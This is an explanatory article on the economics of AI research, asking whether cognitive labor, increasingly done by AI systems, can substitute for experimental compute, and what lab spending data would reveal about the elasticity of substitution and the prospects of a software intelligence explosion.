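# Observable signs that AI research is substituting labor for compute

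## Labor, compute and the dispute over how easily one replaces the other

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) uses two main inputs, cognitive labor and experimental compute. Cognitive labor is the work of choosing problems, inventing methods, writing code and interpreting results. People once did all of it, and AI systems now do a growing part. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test their ideas, mostly by training models and measuring their performance. If AI systems take over most of the cognitive labor, a lab could multiply that labor far faster than anyone can build chips and power stations. How much research would then speed up depends on how far labor can substitute for compute.

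Economists measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and there is also disagreement about whether it changes over time. On the fixed-parameter account, σ is stable, so past estimates also apply to the future. On the adaptive account, σ rises as researchers invent methods suited to plentiful labor and scarce compute.

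### What labor does and what experiments do

Suppose a team suspects that a new optimizer, the rule that sets how a model's weights change during training, would let language models reach the same quality with less compute. The team first needs labor to work out why the rule should help, read what others have tried, write the code and hunt for bugs. Then it trains small models with the old rule and the new one, at four model sizes and five learning rates (which set the size of each weight change), for a total of forty runs. Finally, it plots the gain against model size and has to judge whether the gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

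More labor can replace some of those runs. A researcher who thinks harder about plausible learning rates may need to test two instead of five, and one who watches the results as they come in can stop the hopeless runs early. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a reason to expect such substitution, which is that careful design and selection can replace a larger number of experiments. Their reason to doubt it is that ideas eventually need a test that takes a lot of compute. The optimizer team, for example, can't know for certain what happens at full size without a full-size run.

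An AI company uses its chips to run experiments, train the final version of each model it releases, serve those models to customers, and run AI systems that do research work, such as writing the optimizer team's code. This last use, called research inference, counts as cognitive labor here, although it uses the same chips as the experiments. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips among the four uses. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training, and Whitfill and Wu had to apply that single ratio to every lab and year in their data.

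Papers also differ in what they call compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it means the hardware that runs copies of an AI researcher. The paper leaves experimental compute for future work but notes that it could be a strong complement to labor. Its σ describes how well one research task replaces another, while the σ in this dispute describes how well compute and labor replace each other.

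### The formula and its speed limit

Both sides of the dispute reason with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. This one has a constant elasticity of substitution, hence its abbreviation, CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labor and α is the weight on compute. K, L and Y all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way to express σ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

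σ is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by one percent. If labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to compute and σ is 0.7, a cost-minimizing lab will use about 7 percent more compute per unit of labor. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one lowers the value of the other. The boundary case, σ = 1 (where ρ is zero), is called Cobb–Douglas.

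If compute stays fixed while labor grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, uses this ceiling to show how much the value of ρ matters. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ). The paces below are multiples of today's and don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

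| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times today's labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

Small differences in ρ near zero thus change the ceiling greatly, but they change the pace of progress toward it much less. The ceiling also depends on the choice of equal weights. If labs spend efficiently, α is compute's share of today's research spending, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that share at roughly two-thirds for leading labs. With that weight, the ceiling drops from about 6 to about 3 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2.

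The ceiling matters for what Davidson and others call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, the improved systems make further improvements faster, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is below 1, this can happen only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They consider that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off the explosion on their own.

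### A number from manufacturing

The fixed-parameter account entered the debate through a borrowed estimate. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that shortages of compute would probably stop a software-only acceleration early. They first noted that, among the software fields they had looked at, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they conceded that it cannot show how far labor could replace them.

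Erdil and Barnett had no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7. At that value, they wrote, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from and reconstructed the argument as the ceiling of 6 on speed in the table. The two claims differ slightly, because a ceiling on speed limits how far progress goes only if ideas also get harder to find, so that a capped research effort yields less and less.

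Oberfield and Raval built their estimate up from individual factories, combining substitution within each plant with the shift of business between plants that use more machinery and plants that use less. In the 2014 version, the elasticity had been stable since 1970 and was substantially higher in less-developed countries. The version published in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval 2021) is less favorable to labor, with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline since 1970. Borrowing that range would therefore imply ceilings between 2 and 5, at equal weights.

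The manufacturing estimate of σ may not apply to AI research. Factory capital consists of machines and buildings that make goods, not trials that tell engineers which good to make. Epoch AI called its own evidence low in quality and allowed that σ in AI research might be 1 or more, but treated the manufacturing figure as a reason for caution.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson raised objections, several of which would hold even if σ never changed. Economists estimate ρ from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, but a forecast of automated research needs the formula to hold across factors of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson also found a ceiling of 6 implausibly low, because abundant labor in AI research could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early, and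 optimize every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running smaller experiments. He based this last objection on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so it is an informed judgment about σ rather than a measurement.

Davidson also questioned whether compute is the right input to hold fixed, since researchers need experiments and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest training runs of the day. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replied that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over ten years, yet progress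 has not visibly slowed. The choice of input greatly affects Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, which was about 2.6 with compute as the input and about zero with near-frontier experiments.

The adaptive account arises from the objection that most estimates cover too short a period. According to Davidson, they capture what happens within a year or so of a change in inputs, and estimates over longer periods are higher. He cited the economist Charles Jones's explanation that people need time to invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A lab that suddenly acquired millions of AI researchers would gain little at first. Once it had reorganized its work around them, the bottleneck would loosen and ρ would be near zero. Human organizations take years or decades to make such changes, but Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

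### What Jones's argument supports

*Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones, 2003) addresses a puzzle about whole economies. Growth in the United States had been steady for 125 years while the price of equipment fell, and in standard theory that combination requires σ = 1. But most estimates of σ were below 1, and capital's share of income, which would be constant if σ were 1, varied considerably. In the American motor vehicle industry, that share fell from 41 percent in 1960 to 22 percent in 1996.

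Jones's solution was to treat each production technique as an idea that specifies an amount of capital per worker and the output per worker it yields. In the simplest version of the model, giving workers more capital than a technique requires does not raise output at all, so σ is zero for a single technique. But research keeps producing new techniques. Jones modeled each discovery as two draws from separate Pareto distributions, one for the productivity of labor and one for the productivity of capital. Very high draws from these distributions are rare but always possible. At any ratio of capital to labor, the economy uses the best technique found so far, and the curve joining the best techniques across all ratios approaches Cobb–Douglas. In a simulation with 300 techniques, the fitted slope on logarithmic axes was 0.336, compared with the one-third that the theory predicts.

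So the same economy can have a low σ in the short run and a σ of 1 in the long run. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, get a similar pattern from a different mechanism, in which the choice of technology determines the long-run elasticity and the cost of changing technology keeps the inputs complementary for a while. For example, the optimizer team's practice of running forty trials suits a lab with a certain amount of compute per researcher. With a hundred times the labor, a quite different way of testing optimizers might be best.

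Jones's paper gives Davidson less empirical support. The long-run value of exactly 1 follows from the Pareto assumption, and Jones offered it as a possible solution to his puzzle, without a direct long-run estimate to support it. He also passed on a warning that long-run estimates close to 1 typically come from time-series studies that ignore technological change, which biases them toward 1. This weakens the argument from higher long-run estimates.

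The paper also doesn't address timescales of days or weeks. In its fullest simulation, the stock of techniques grows by about 10 percent a year regardless of what else happens, and testing whether a technique works requires no resources. Jones had in mind economies that gain capital per worker, whereas automated AI research would have ever less compute per unit of labor. The model also covers a fall in capital per worker. Techniques that need little capital are easier to find, though each worker produces less with them.

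Sceptics can reply that testing is not free, because machine learning is an empirical subject and someone still has to run the experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. This applies to new research methods as much as to new models. If an AI researcher proposes a way to judge optimizers from tiny runs, the lab has to check its results against large runs before relying on it, which uses the compute the method is supposed to save. Davidson is right that labor could in principle replace compute entirely, since with unlimited AI labor the researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but he does not think this is feasible. The underlying disagreement is over how much compute and calendar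 time it takes to find compute-saving methods, and Jones's model includes neither quantity.

Davidson thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite compute limits. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year with no new hardware. His final forecast uses a constant ρ, set higher to allow for adaptation. Even ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, would not guarantee an explosion. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, allowing for compute's share in a Cobb–Douglas formula cuts the returns to research to a third, which puts all their estimates below the level an explosion requires.

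### Moving along the curve and changing its shape

A lab can replace compute with labor without any change in σ. If ρ = −0.4 and the weights are equal, a lab that loses half its experimental compute needs 2.6 times the labor to keep its pace, according to the formula, compared with twice the labor at σ = 1. An observer who sees the lab get by on half the compute has seen substitution but learned almost nothing about σ, because no one measures cognitive labor finely enough to tell 2.6 from 2. Only deeper cuts separate the two cases. With a quarter of the compute, the lab needs 29 times the labor at ρ = −0.4 and 4 times at σ = 1. Below about 18 percent of today's compute, no amount of labor is enough to keep the pace at ρ = −0.4.

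Changes in relative prices can shift a lab's mix of labor and compute without changing σ. If AI makes cognitive labor ten times cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing lab with a constant σ of 0.7 will cut its compute per unit of labor about fivefold. Even a shift that dramatic is what a fixed σ predicts. New methods can also shift the ratio through biased technical change, which is progress that raises the productivity of one input more than the other. If a new method halves the compute that every experiment needs, labs will change their mix of inputs even if σ stays the same.

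A change in a different elasticity, the response of output to an input, can also be mistaken for a change in σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that since the launch of coding agents, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, has raised the productivity of AI research by roughly 9 percent. The effect has grown recently, but a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 percent. They stress that such responses need not stay constant. However, the response of output to an input varies with the mix of inputs even when σ is fixed. At ρ = −0.4, one percent more labor raises the pace by half a percent today, but by only 0.06 percent once labor has grown a thousandfold.

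For σ itself to have risen, the curve must have changed shape. Each further cut in compute would still require more labor than the one before, but that requirement would have to climb more slowly than it used to. Jones's model complicates this because its flatter long-run curve follows from a distribution of ideas that never changes. Someone who thinks the parameters are fixed could therefore accept all of his argument and reply that past data measured the short-run σ, when the long-run σ was the relevant one.

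## Working out what each account predicts before looking at data

The fixed-parameter and adaptive accounts make different predictions about how a lab's mix of inputs responds to prices. Two quantities describe that mix: experimental compute per unit of cognitive labor, and the spending ratio, which is spending on experimental compute divided by spending on cognitive labor. Both depend on the relative price, the cost of a unit of labor divided by the cost of a unit of compute.

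### From prices to ratios

Suppose a lab has chosen a pace of research and wants the cheapest mix of labor and compute that delivers it. Whitfill and Wu treat this choice separately from the lab's decisions about training and serving models, so those decisions don't enter the calculation. The lab shifts money between labor and compute until the last dollar spent on each adds equally to the pace. Applied to the CES formula, with w as the cost of a unit of labor and r as the cost of a unit of compute, this condition gives:

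K/L = [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (w/r)^σ

Compute per unit of labor therefore moves with the relative price raised to the power σ. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope σ, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by fitting that slope. Multiplying both sides by r/w gives the spending ratio:

rK/(wL) = [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

Oberfield and Raval use the same relationship for capital and labor in factories. Neither formula includes the size of the research budget. In this model, doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort, so a lab that only grows has no reason to change its ratio of labor to compute.

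The last column of the table shows how a tenfold fall in the price of labor relative to compute would affect a lab that previously spent $2 on experimental compute for every $1 on labor.

| σ | Compute per unit of labor | Spending ratio | Compute spending per $1 of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 3.2-fold | rises 3.2-fold | $6.30 |
| 1 | falls 10-fold | stays the same | $2.00 |
| 2 | falls 100-fold | falls 10-fold | $0.20 |

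Compute per unit of labor falls in every row, so a fall shows only that labs respond to prices. The spending ratio is more informative because whether it rises or falls depends on whether σ is above or below 1. At σ = 0.5, the lab uses less compute per unit of labor, yet compute's share of the research budget rises from 67 to 86 percent, because the price of labor falls by a larger factor than the lab's use of labor relative to compute rises.

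The spending ratio is also easier to measure, because anyone with access to the accounts can add up dollars, while nobody has a good unit for cognitive labor. An observer who knows only that labor has become cheaper relative to compute can tell whether σ is above or below 1 from the direction in which the spending ratio moves. Estimating the value of σ also requires knowing how much cheaper labor has become.

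The same accounts bear on how badly a lab needs compute today. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of that input. They argue that even if the lab doesn't minimize costs, the shares still reflect what it believes more labor or compute would add. So if compute's share rises as labor gets cheaper, that suggests the lab sees compute as a tightening bottleneck.

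### A response that outlasts the price change

To separate the two accounts, suppose the tenfold fall in the relative price happens once and the price then stays constant. On the fixed-parameter account, σ is 0.4 throughout. On the adaptive account, σ starts at 0.4 and rises to 1 as researchers find methods that make better use of cheap labor.

| Stage | Fixed σ: fall in compute per unit of labor | Fixed σ: spending ratio | Rising σ: fall in compute per unit of labor | Rising σ: spending ratio |
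|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2.5-fold | 4 times its old level | 2.5-fold | 4 times its old level |
| Half adapted (σ = 0.7) | 2.5-fold | 4 times | 5-fold | 2 times |
| Fully adapted (σ = 1) | 2.5-fold | 4 times | 10-fold | back to its old level |

The first row is the same for both accounts, so even accurate early data cannot distinguish them. The distinctive sign of adaptation is a response that keeps growing after the price stops changing. The ratio of compute spending to labor spending should also rise and then fall. A lab that started at $2 of compute per $1 of labor would go to $8, then $4, then back to $2. Someone who saw only the rise to $8 would conclude that labor is a poor replacement for compute, which would be premature on the adaptive account.

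In practice, prices rarely fall in a single step and then stay constant. If the relative price of labor keeps falling, a fixed σ of 0.4 implies the same 2.5-fold drop in compute per unit of labor for every tenfold fall in price, whereas a rising σ implies larger drops later. A continuing price decline makes the test weaker, because the observer has to separate delayed responses to old prices from quick responses to new ones.

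Slow adjustment complicates even the clean case, because labs sign multi-year chip contracts and need time to reorganize research teams. Oberfield and Raval note that their manufacturing estimate is a long-run elasticity and therefore an upper bound on the short-run one. A lab with a stable long-run σ of 1 and a slow response could show the same 2.5-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold falls as a lab whose researchers were inventing new methods. A growing response is therefore evidence against a σ of 0.4 over every period, but it doesn't show whether the lab invented anything.

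A second price change over the same range could help show whether the first response was slow because labs had to invent new methods or because contracts held them back. Methods remain available once invented, so a lab that spent two years developing ways to work with little compute should adjust much faster the next time. If contracts caused the delay, the second response would probably be as slow as the first.

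### When AI researchers run on the same chips

The relative price of human research labor is a researcher's salary divided by the price of compute. Cheaper chips raise this ratio and push labs toward more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's data, which end in 2024, reflect this situation. Forecasts of automated research concern the opposite case, in which research labor becomes cheaper relative to compute.

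AI labor is different because it also runs on chips, so the price of chips doesn't affect its price relative to compute. Suppose an AI system needs 20 chip-hours to do a day of a researcher's work, and a chip-hour costs $2. The work costs $40, or 20 times as much as a chip-hour of experiments. If the price of a chip-hour doubles, the work costs $80, and the relative price is still 20. The relative price is therefore the number of chip-hours needed per unit of research work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls the inverse of this number efficiency, meaning AI research output per unit of compute. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the relative price to a tenth.

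The spending ratio also becomes simpler. If AI does all the cognitive labor, the ratio is chip-hours spent on experiments divided by chip-hours spent on research inference. Suppose a lab splits its research chips two to one in favor of experiments, and its AI researchers then become ten times as efficient. At σ = 0.5, the lab would move chips into experiments until the ratio was about six to one. At σ = 2, it would move chips into inference until the ratio was one to five. The second outcome would be strong evidence that σ is above 1, because the lab would have responded to more efficient AI researchers by giving them a larger share of its chips and fewer experiments per unit of work.

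Even with perfect data on the split, the size of σ would remain uncertain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. If the spending ratio halves, σ is about 1.6 if efficiency rises threefold, 1.3 if it rises tenfold, and 1.15 if it rises a hundredfold. The cancellation is only approximate when AI systems and experiments need different kinds of chips, and wages still matter as long as people do part of the work.

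### Other causes of the same pattern

Biased technical change is the hardest rival account to rule out. Let b be the productivity of experimental compute relative to that of labor. If better methods raise b while σ stays fixed, compute per unit of labor is multiplied by b^(σ − 1). When σ is below 1, a rise in b lowers this ratio, because the lab needs fewer chip-hours for the same amount of testing. At σ = 0.4, a tenfold rise in b cuts the ratio fourfold. Combined with the 2.5-fold fall from cheaper labor, the total fall is tenfold.

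If b rises gradually after the price change, the lab moves through the same falls of 2.5-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold as on the adaptive account, and its spending ratio rises and then declines in the same way, so the two explanations match at every point. A tenfold gain would not be implausibly large. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take about two years if the gains carried over in full to experiments.

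Timing doesn't resolve this, since cheap labor could itself cause the bias. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) models how the direction of technical change responds to economic conditions. One of its applications is the possibility that the large wage increases of the 1970s in continental Europe led to capital-biased innovation. A lab with plentiful labor and scarce chips has a similar reason to look for methods that save chips, and it would start looking just when the adaptive account predicts that σ will begin to rise.

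The distinction still matters for forecasts. With equal weights and σ = 0.4, unlimited labor can raise the pace of research to at most 1.6 times today's. A tenfold rise in b lifts that ceiling to 16, and it rises further only if b does. With σ = 1 there is no ceiling. Two labs with identical records so far could therefore see very different changes in their pace of research if labor grew a thousandfold.

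Growth in the largest training runs has the opposite effect, at least if near-frontier experiments are the relevant input. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for that case, compute per unit of labor includes the factor (T/x)^(1 − σ), where T is the size of the largest runs and x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still predict the result at full size. When T grows, each experiment needs more compute, and at σ below 1 the lab responds by devoting more compute to each unit of labor. A rise in x works like a rise in b. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year. At σ = 0.4, one year of that growth would raise compute per unit of labor by about 2.5 times, enough to offset the whole effect of a tenfold fall in the price of labor.

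A shortage of chips can also look like substitution. Suppose a lab with σ = 0.5 wants 100 chip-hours per unit of labor at the market price, but its supplier delivers only 50. The lab then behaves as if chips cost four times as much as they do, and an observer who knows only the market price sees compute per unit of labor fall by half with no price change to explain it. If the shortage worsens while prices hold steady, the apparent substitution grows. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that Nvidia's huge share of the AI chip market makes it uncompetitive. They also warn of simultaneity bias, which arises when quantities affect prices while prices affect quantities.

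Two observations could reveal a chip shortage. If a shortage lowered compute per unit of labor, that ratio should recover when more chips arrive, whereas labs would keep using methods that save compute. A shortage also makes every chip-hour more valuable to the lab, whether it runs an experiment or an AI researcher. So once AI does most of the cognitive labor, a shortage should shrink both uses without changing the split between them.

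AI labor can improve without becoming cheaper per hour. Cunningham and colleagues model AI labor as the quantity of inference compute multiplied by a quality factor that rises with model capability. The estimates they draw on imply that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index increases AI labor by 16 to 35 percent, so ten points multiply it by about 4 to 20. An observer who tracks the hourly price of AI work might therefore believe the relative price had stopped falling even though the price of a given amount of research was still going down. Even if σ were fixed, the response to price would then look delayed. Pricing finished work of a given standard, such as a correctly implemented and debugged optimizer, instead of hours avoids this error.

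However, having more researchers may not make up for lower research quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments, which would raise the productivity of compute. An improvement in labor would then appear in the data as compute-saving technical change.

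Finally, AI may replace people without replacing any compute. Imagine a lab that spends $60 million a year on experiments and $40 million on 100 researchers. AI systems take over half of the researchers' work for $10 million, and the lab lays off 50 of them. Experimental compute per employee doubles, total spending on chips rises from $60 million to $70 million, and the spending ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Yet the lab runs the same experiments and does the same amount of thinking as before. Counts of employees or of code written by AI systems measure this exchange of one kind of labor for another and provide little evidence about σ between labor and compute. Total spending on chips is also misleading because it includes research inference.

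### Why one history of prices and quantities is not enough

The difficulty with biased technical change is general. In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that a single economy's record of output, inputs and prices is not enough to identify both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change, because many combinations of the two fit any such record equally well.

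For example, a lab's compute per unit of labor might fall fivefold after the price of labor relative to compute falls tenfold. If σ = 0.7, the price change explains the whole fall. If σ = 0.4, compute must also have become about three times as productive relative to labor, and if σ = 0.8, about a third as productive. Each year of data adds another observation of the mix of compute and labor, but b may also have changed that year. Data on the pace of research can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the overall productivity of research can change too.

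Ignoring the bias can make a constant σ appear to rise. Suppose σ is 0.4 throughout and b doubles in each of two periods. In the first period, cheaper chips make human labor ten times more expensive relative to compute. An analyst who assumes that b is constant would estimate σ at about 0.2. In the second period, AI makes labor ten times cheaper relative to compute, and the same method gives about 0.6. The analyst would report that σ had more than doubled, although only the direction of the price change had reversed.

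One solution is to make an assumption about how technology changes. *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, by McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, challenged the view that both quantities can't be estimated together. They used Monte Carlo simulations, in which the true values are known, to find when a method recovers those values. Their preferred approach estimates the production function jointly with the equations for cost-minimizing behavior, so that one value of σ has to fit both. They also normalize the function by measuring everything relative to a baseline. The CES formula in this dispute does the same by setting today's values to 1.

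The method needs an assumed path for the productivity of each input. Stewart's *Normalized CES Supply Systems* describes a version that lets each productivity grow smoothly at a constant, rising or falling rate. Using US data for 1953–98, Stewart closely reproduced an earlier estimate of σ, at about 0.55. But when he required both productivities to grow at constant rates, the best-fitting value rose to 0.998. Stewart attributes such results to a mathematical breakdown of the system at σ = 1 and advises researchers to distrust them. This is a problem for anyone testing the adaptive account, which predicts an estimate close to 1.

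Better data don't necessarily help either. In *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, Stewart and Li applied the method to Canadian accounts for 1961–2012, which they considered nearly ideal for it. Several combinations of σ and bias fitted almost equally well, and Stewart and Li concluded that their results were an instance of the impossibility theorem.

A wrong assumption about technical change also pushes the estimate of σ in a particular direction. In simulations from *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2012), assuming that technical change favors neither input tends to pull the estimate toward 1. Assuming that it raises only the productivity of labor generally makes the estimate too high when the true value is below 1. *The Identification of Directed Technical Change Revisited* (2014) adds that using the wrong production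 function can lead to false findings about which input technical change favors.

Such choices greatly affect published results. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two choices of method. That drop is as large as the rise from 0.4 to 1 in the adaptive example, so an apparent rise in σ for AI research means little if the earlier and later estimates come from different methods.

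The other solution is to use price differences that are unrelated to the bias of technical change. Oberfield and Raval compared many factories at the same point in time, so they did not have to assume anything about how technology had evolved. They could then repeat the comparison for different years to see whether σ had changed. The equivalent for AI research would be to compare teams that know the same methods but face different relative prices, for example because one has a much smaller allocation of chips. This works only if the allocation does not depend on the research itself. Managers tend to give chips to the projects that need them, but randomized designs avoid that problem.

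Data on a larger panel of firms can also help. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu's *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* used data on individual Spanish firms to separate productivity growth that favored labor from growth that favored neither input, and found that each raised output by about 2 percent a year. AI research has only a handful of frontier labs, so a similar study would probably have to compare teams or projects.

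Estimates for teams would not translate directly into an estimate for a lab. Oberfield and Raval's overall elasticity includes the shift of business between factories, which matters more when factories differ more in how much capital they use. In the 2014 version, this is why India's elasticity is 1.15 and that of the United States is about 0.7. A lab could similarly raise its overall σ by moving work from projects that need a lot of compute to ones that need little, even if no team had found a better way to replace experiments with thought. The rise would be real but limited by how much useful work the low-compute projects could absorb.

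AI labs can also measure the bias directly, which is rarely possible for whole economies. The impossibility theorem applies to market data, whereas a lab can test how small an experiment can be and still predict the result at full size. Suppose labor has become 100 times cheaper, x has risen tenfold and the largest training runs have not grown. Compute per unit of labor would fall about 25-fold if σ were 0.4, and 100-fold if σ were 1. An observer who saw the 25-fold fall without knowing that x had risen would estimate σ at 0.7.

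## Measuring compute per researcher and the division of research spending

Estimating σ from a lab's behavior requires five data series: the number of researchers, their pay, the price of compute, the compute used for experiments, and the compute used to run AI systems that do research work. Labs publish little of this. Whitfill and Wu pieced together the first four series for OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Their main regressions use 27 firm-years (one lab in one year), although the dates they list add up to 25.

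### Building the series

The headcount should cover only the people who do research, because a lab's total staff may grow at a different rate. If a lab grows from 200 employees, 150 of them researchers, to 2,000 employees, 800 of them researchers, while its experimental compute grows 100-fold, compute per employee rises 10-fold but compute per researcher rises about 19-fold. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They note that this is not a problem if the proportion of researchers stayed constant. A constant proportion seems unlikely at OpenAI, which had to build a consumer business around ChatGPT after launching it in 2022.

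Data on pay are harder to find. DeepMind's financial statements cover 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. For those 13 firm-years, Whitfill and Wu divided total staff costs by headcount. For the rest, they took the salary of a mid-level research scientist from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary made up 40 percent of total compensation. OpenAI's series therefore switches in 2019 from the average pay of all staff to the estimated pay of one grade of researcher. This switch alone could create a jump in the relative price of labor. If stock grants grew faster than salaries, the series also understates how much more expensive researchers became.

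Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the hourly rental rate of the chips each lab was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and its H100 in 2024. They divided that rate by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that the chip can do in an hour. They had to guess the mix of chips in each year. Labs buy chips as well as rent them, but Whitfill and Wu cite evidence that the two methods give fairly similar prices.

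Their weakest series is experimental compute, which they call research compute. They took estimates of training compute from a public database of notable AI models, added up the estimates for each lab by year, and assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as training. When a lab released no major model in a year, they repeated the previous year's figure. They consider this the coarsest of their variables.

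They left AI systems out of cognitive labor, assuming that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. It would be indefensible for 2026, so anyone extending the series would need to count inference used for research as labor.

### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu ran a logarithmic regression of compute per employee on the relative price, allowing each lab its own baseline so that lasting differences between labs would not affect the estimate of σ. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

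They then changed the unit from raw compute to near-frontier experiments. The number of these that a lab can run is its experimental compute divided by its training compute, times the extrapolation factor. To make this change, they added training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

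Both estimates have wide margins of error. With standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the underlying data, the 95 percent range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and about −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. The manufacturing range of 0.5 to 0.7 falls just within the range for near-frontier experiments, the more pessimistic estimate.

An invented example shows why the two estimates differ so much. Suppose that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor, the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, and a lab's experimental compute per employee grows 300-fold. The lab now spends 30 times as much on compute for each dollar of pay. If the input is raw compute, the lab has shifted its spending toward the input that got cheaper, and σ is about 2.5. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100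 times as much relative to labor, and the lab runs about 70 percent fewer of them per employee. σ is about 0.26 when the input is near-frontier experiments, because spending has shifted toward an input that got more expensive.

Real research presumably lies between these extremes, since only some experiments have to grow with the frontier. Suppose that in the same example the typical useful experiment grows with the square root of the largest runs, or about 32-fold. Each experiment would then cost about three times as much relative to labor, yet the lab would run more than nine times as many per employee. No value of σ can explain that through prices alone, so something else must have changed, such as the productivity of experiments relative to labor. Interpreting a series of compute per researcher therefore requires knowing how large experiments have to be.

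Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The raw-compute version has relatively better data. But if it were correctly specified, controlling for training compute should not have changed the coefficient on the relative price, and the coefficient changed drastically. This is evidence against the raw-compute version, but both versions could be wrong.

The experiment-based estimate has its own problem. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this in effect holds one of the inputs constant and could make the estimate badly wrong. The logarithm of experimental compute is the logarithm of training compute minus a constant, and training compute is already a control, so experimental compute drops out of the regression. The regression then measures only the relationship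 between headcount and relative prices at a given scale of training. An estimate near zero means that labs of a given scale employed about as many people whether labor was cheap or expensive relative to compute. That could reflect strong complementarity, but labs that were hiring as fast as they could would produce the same result.

Whitfill and Wu also reran both regressions with different samples and methods.

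| Version | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
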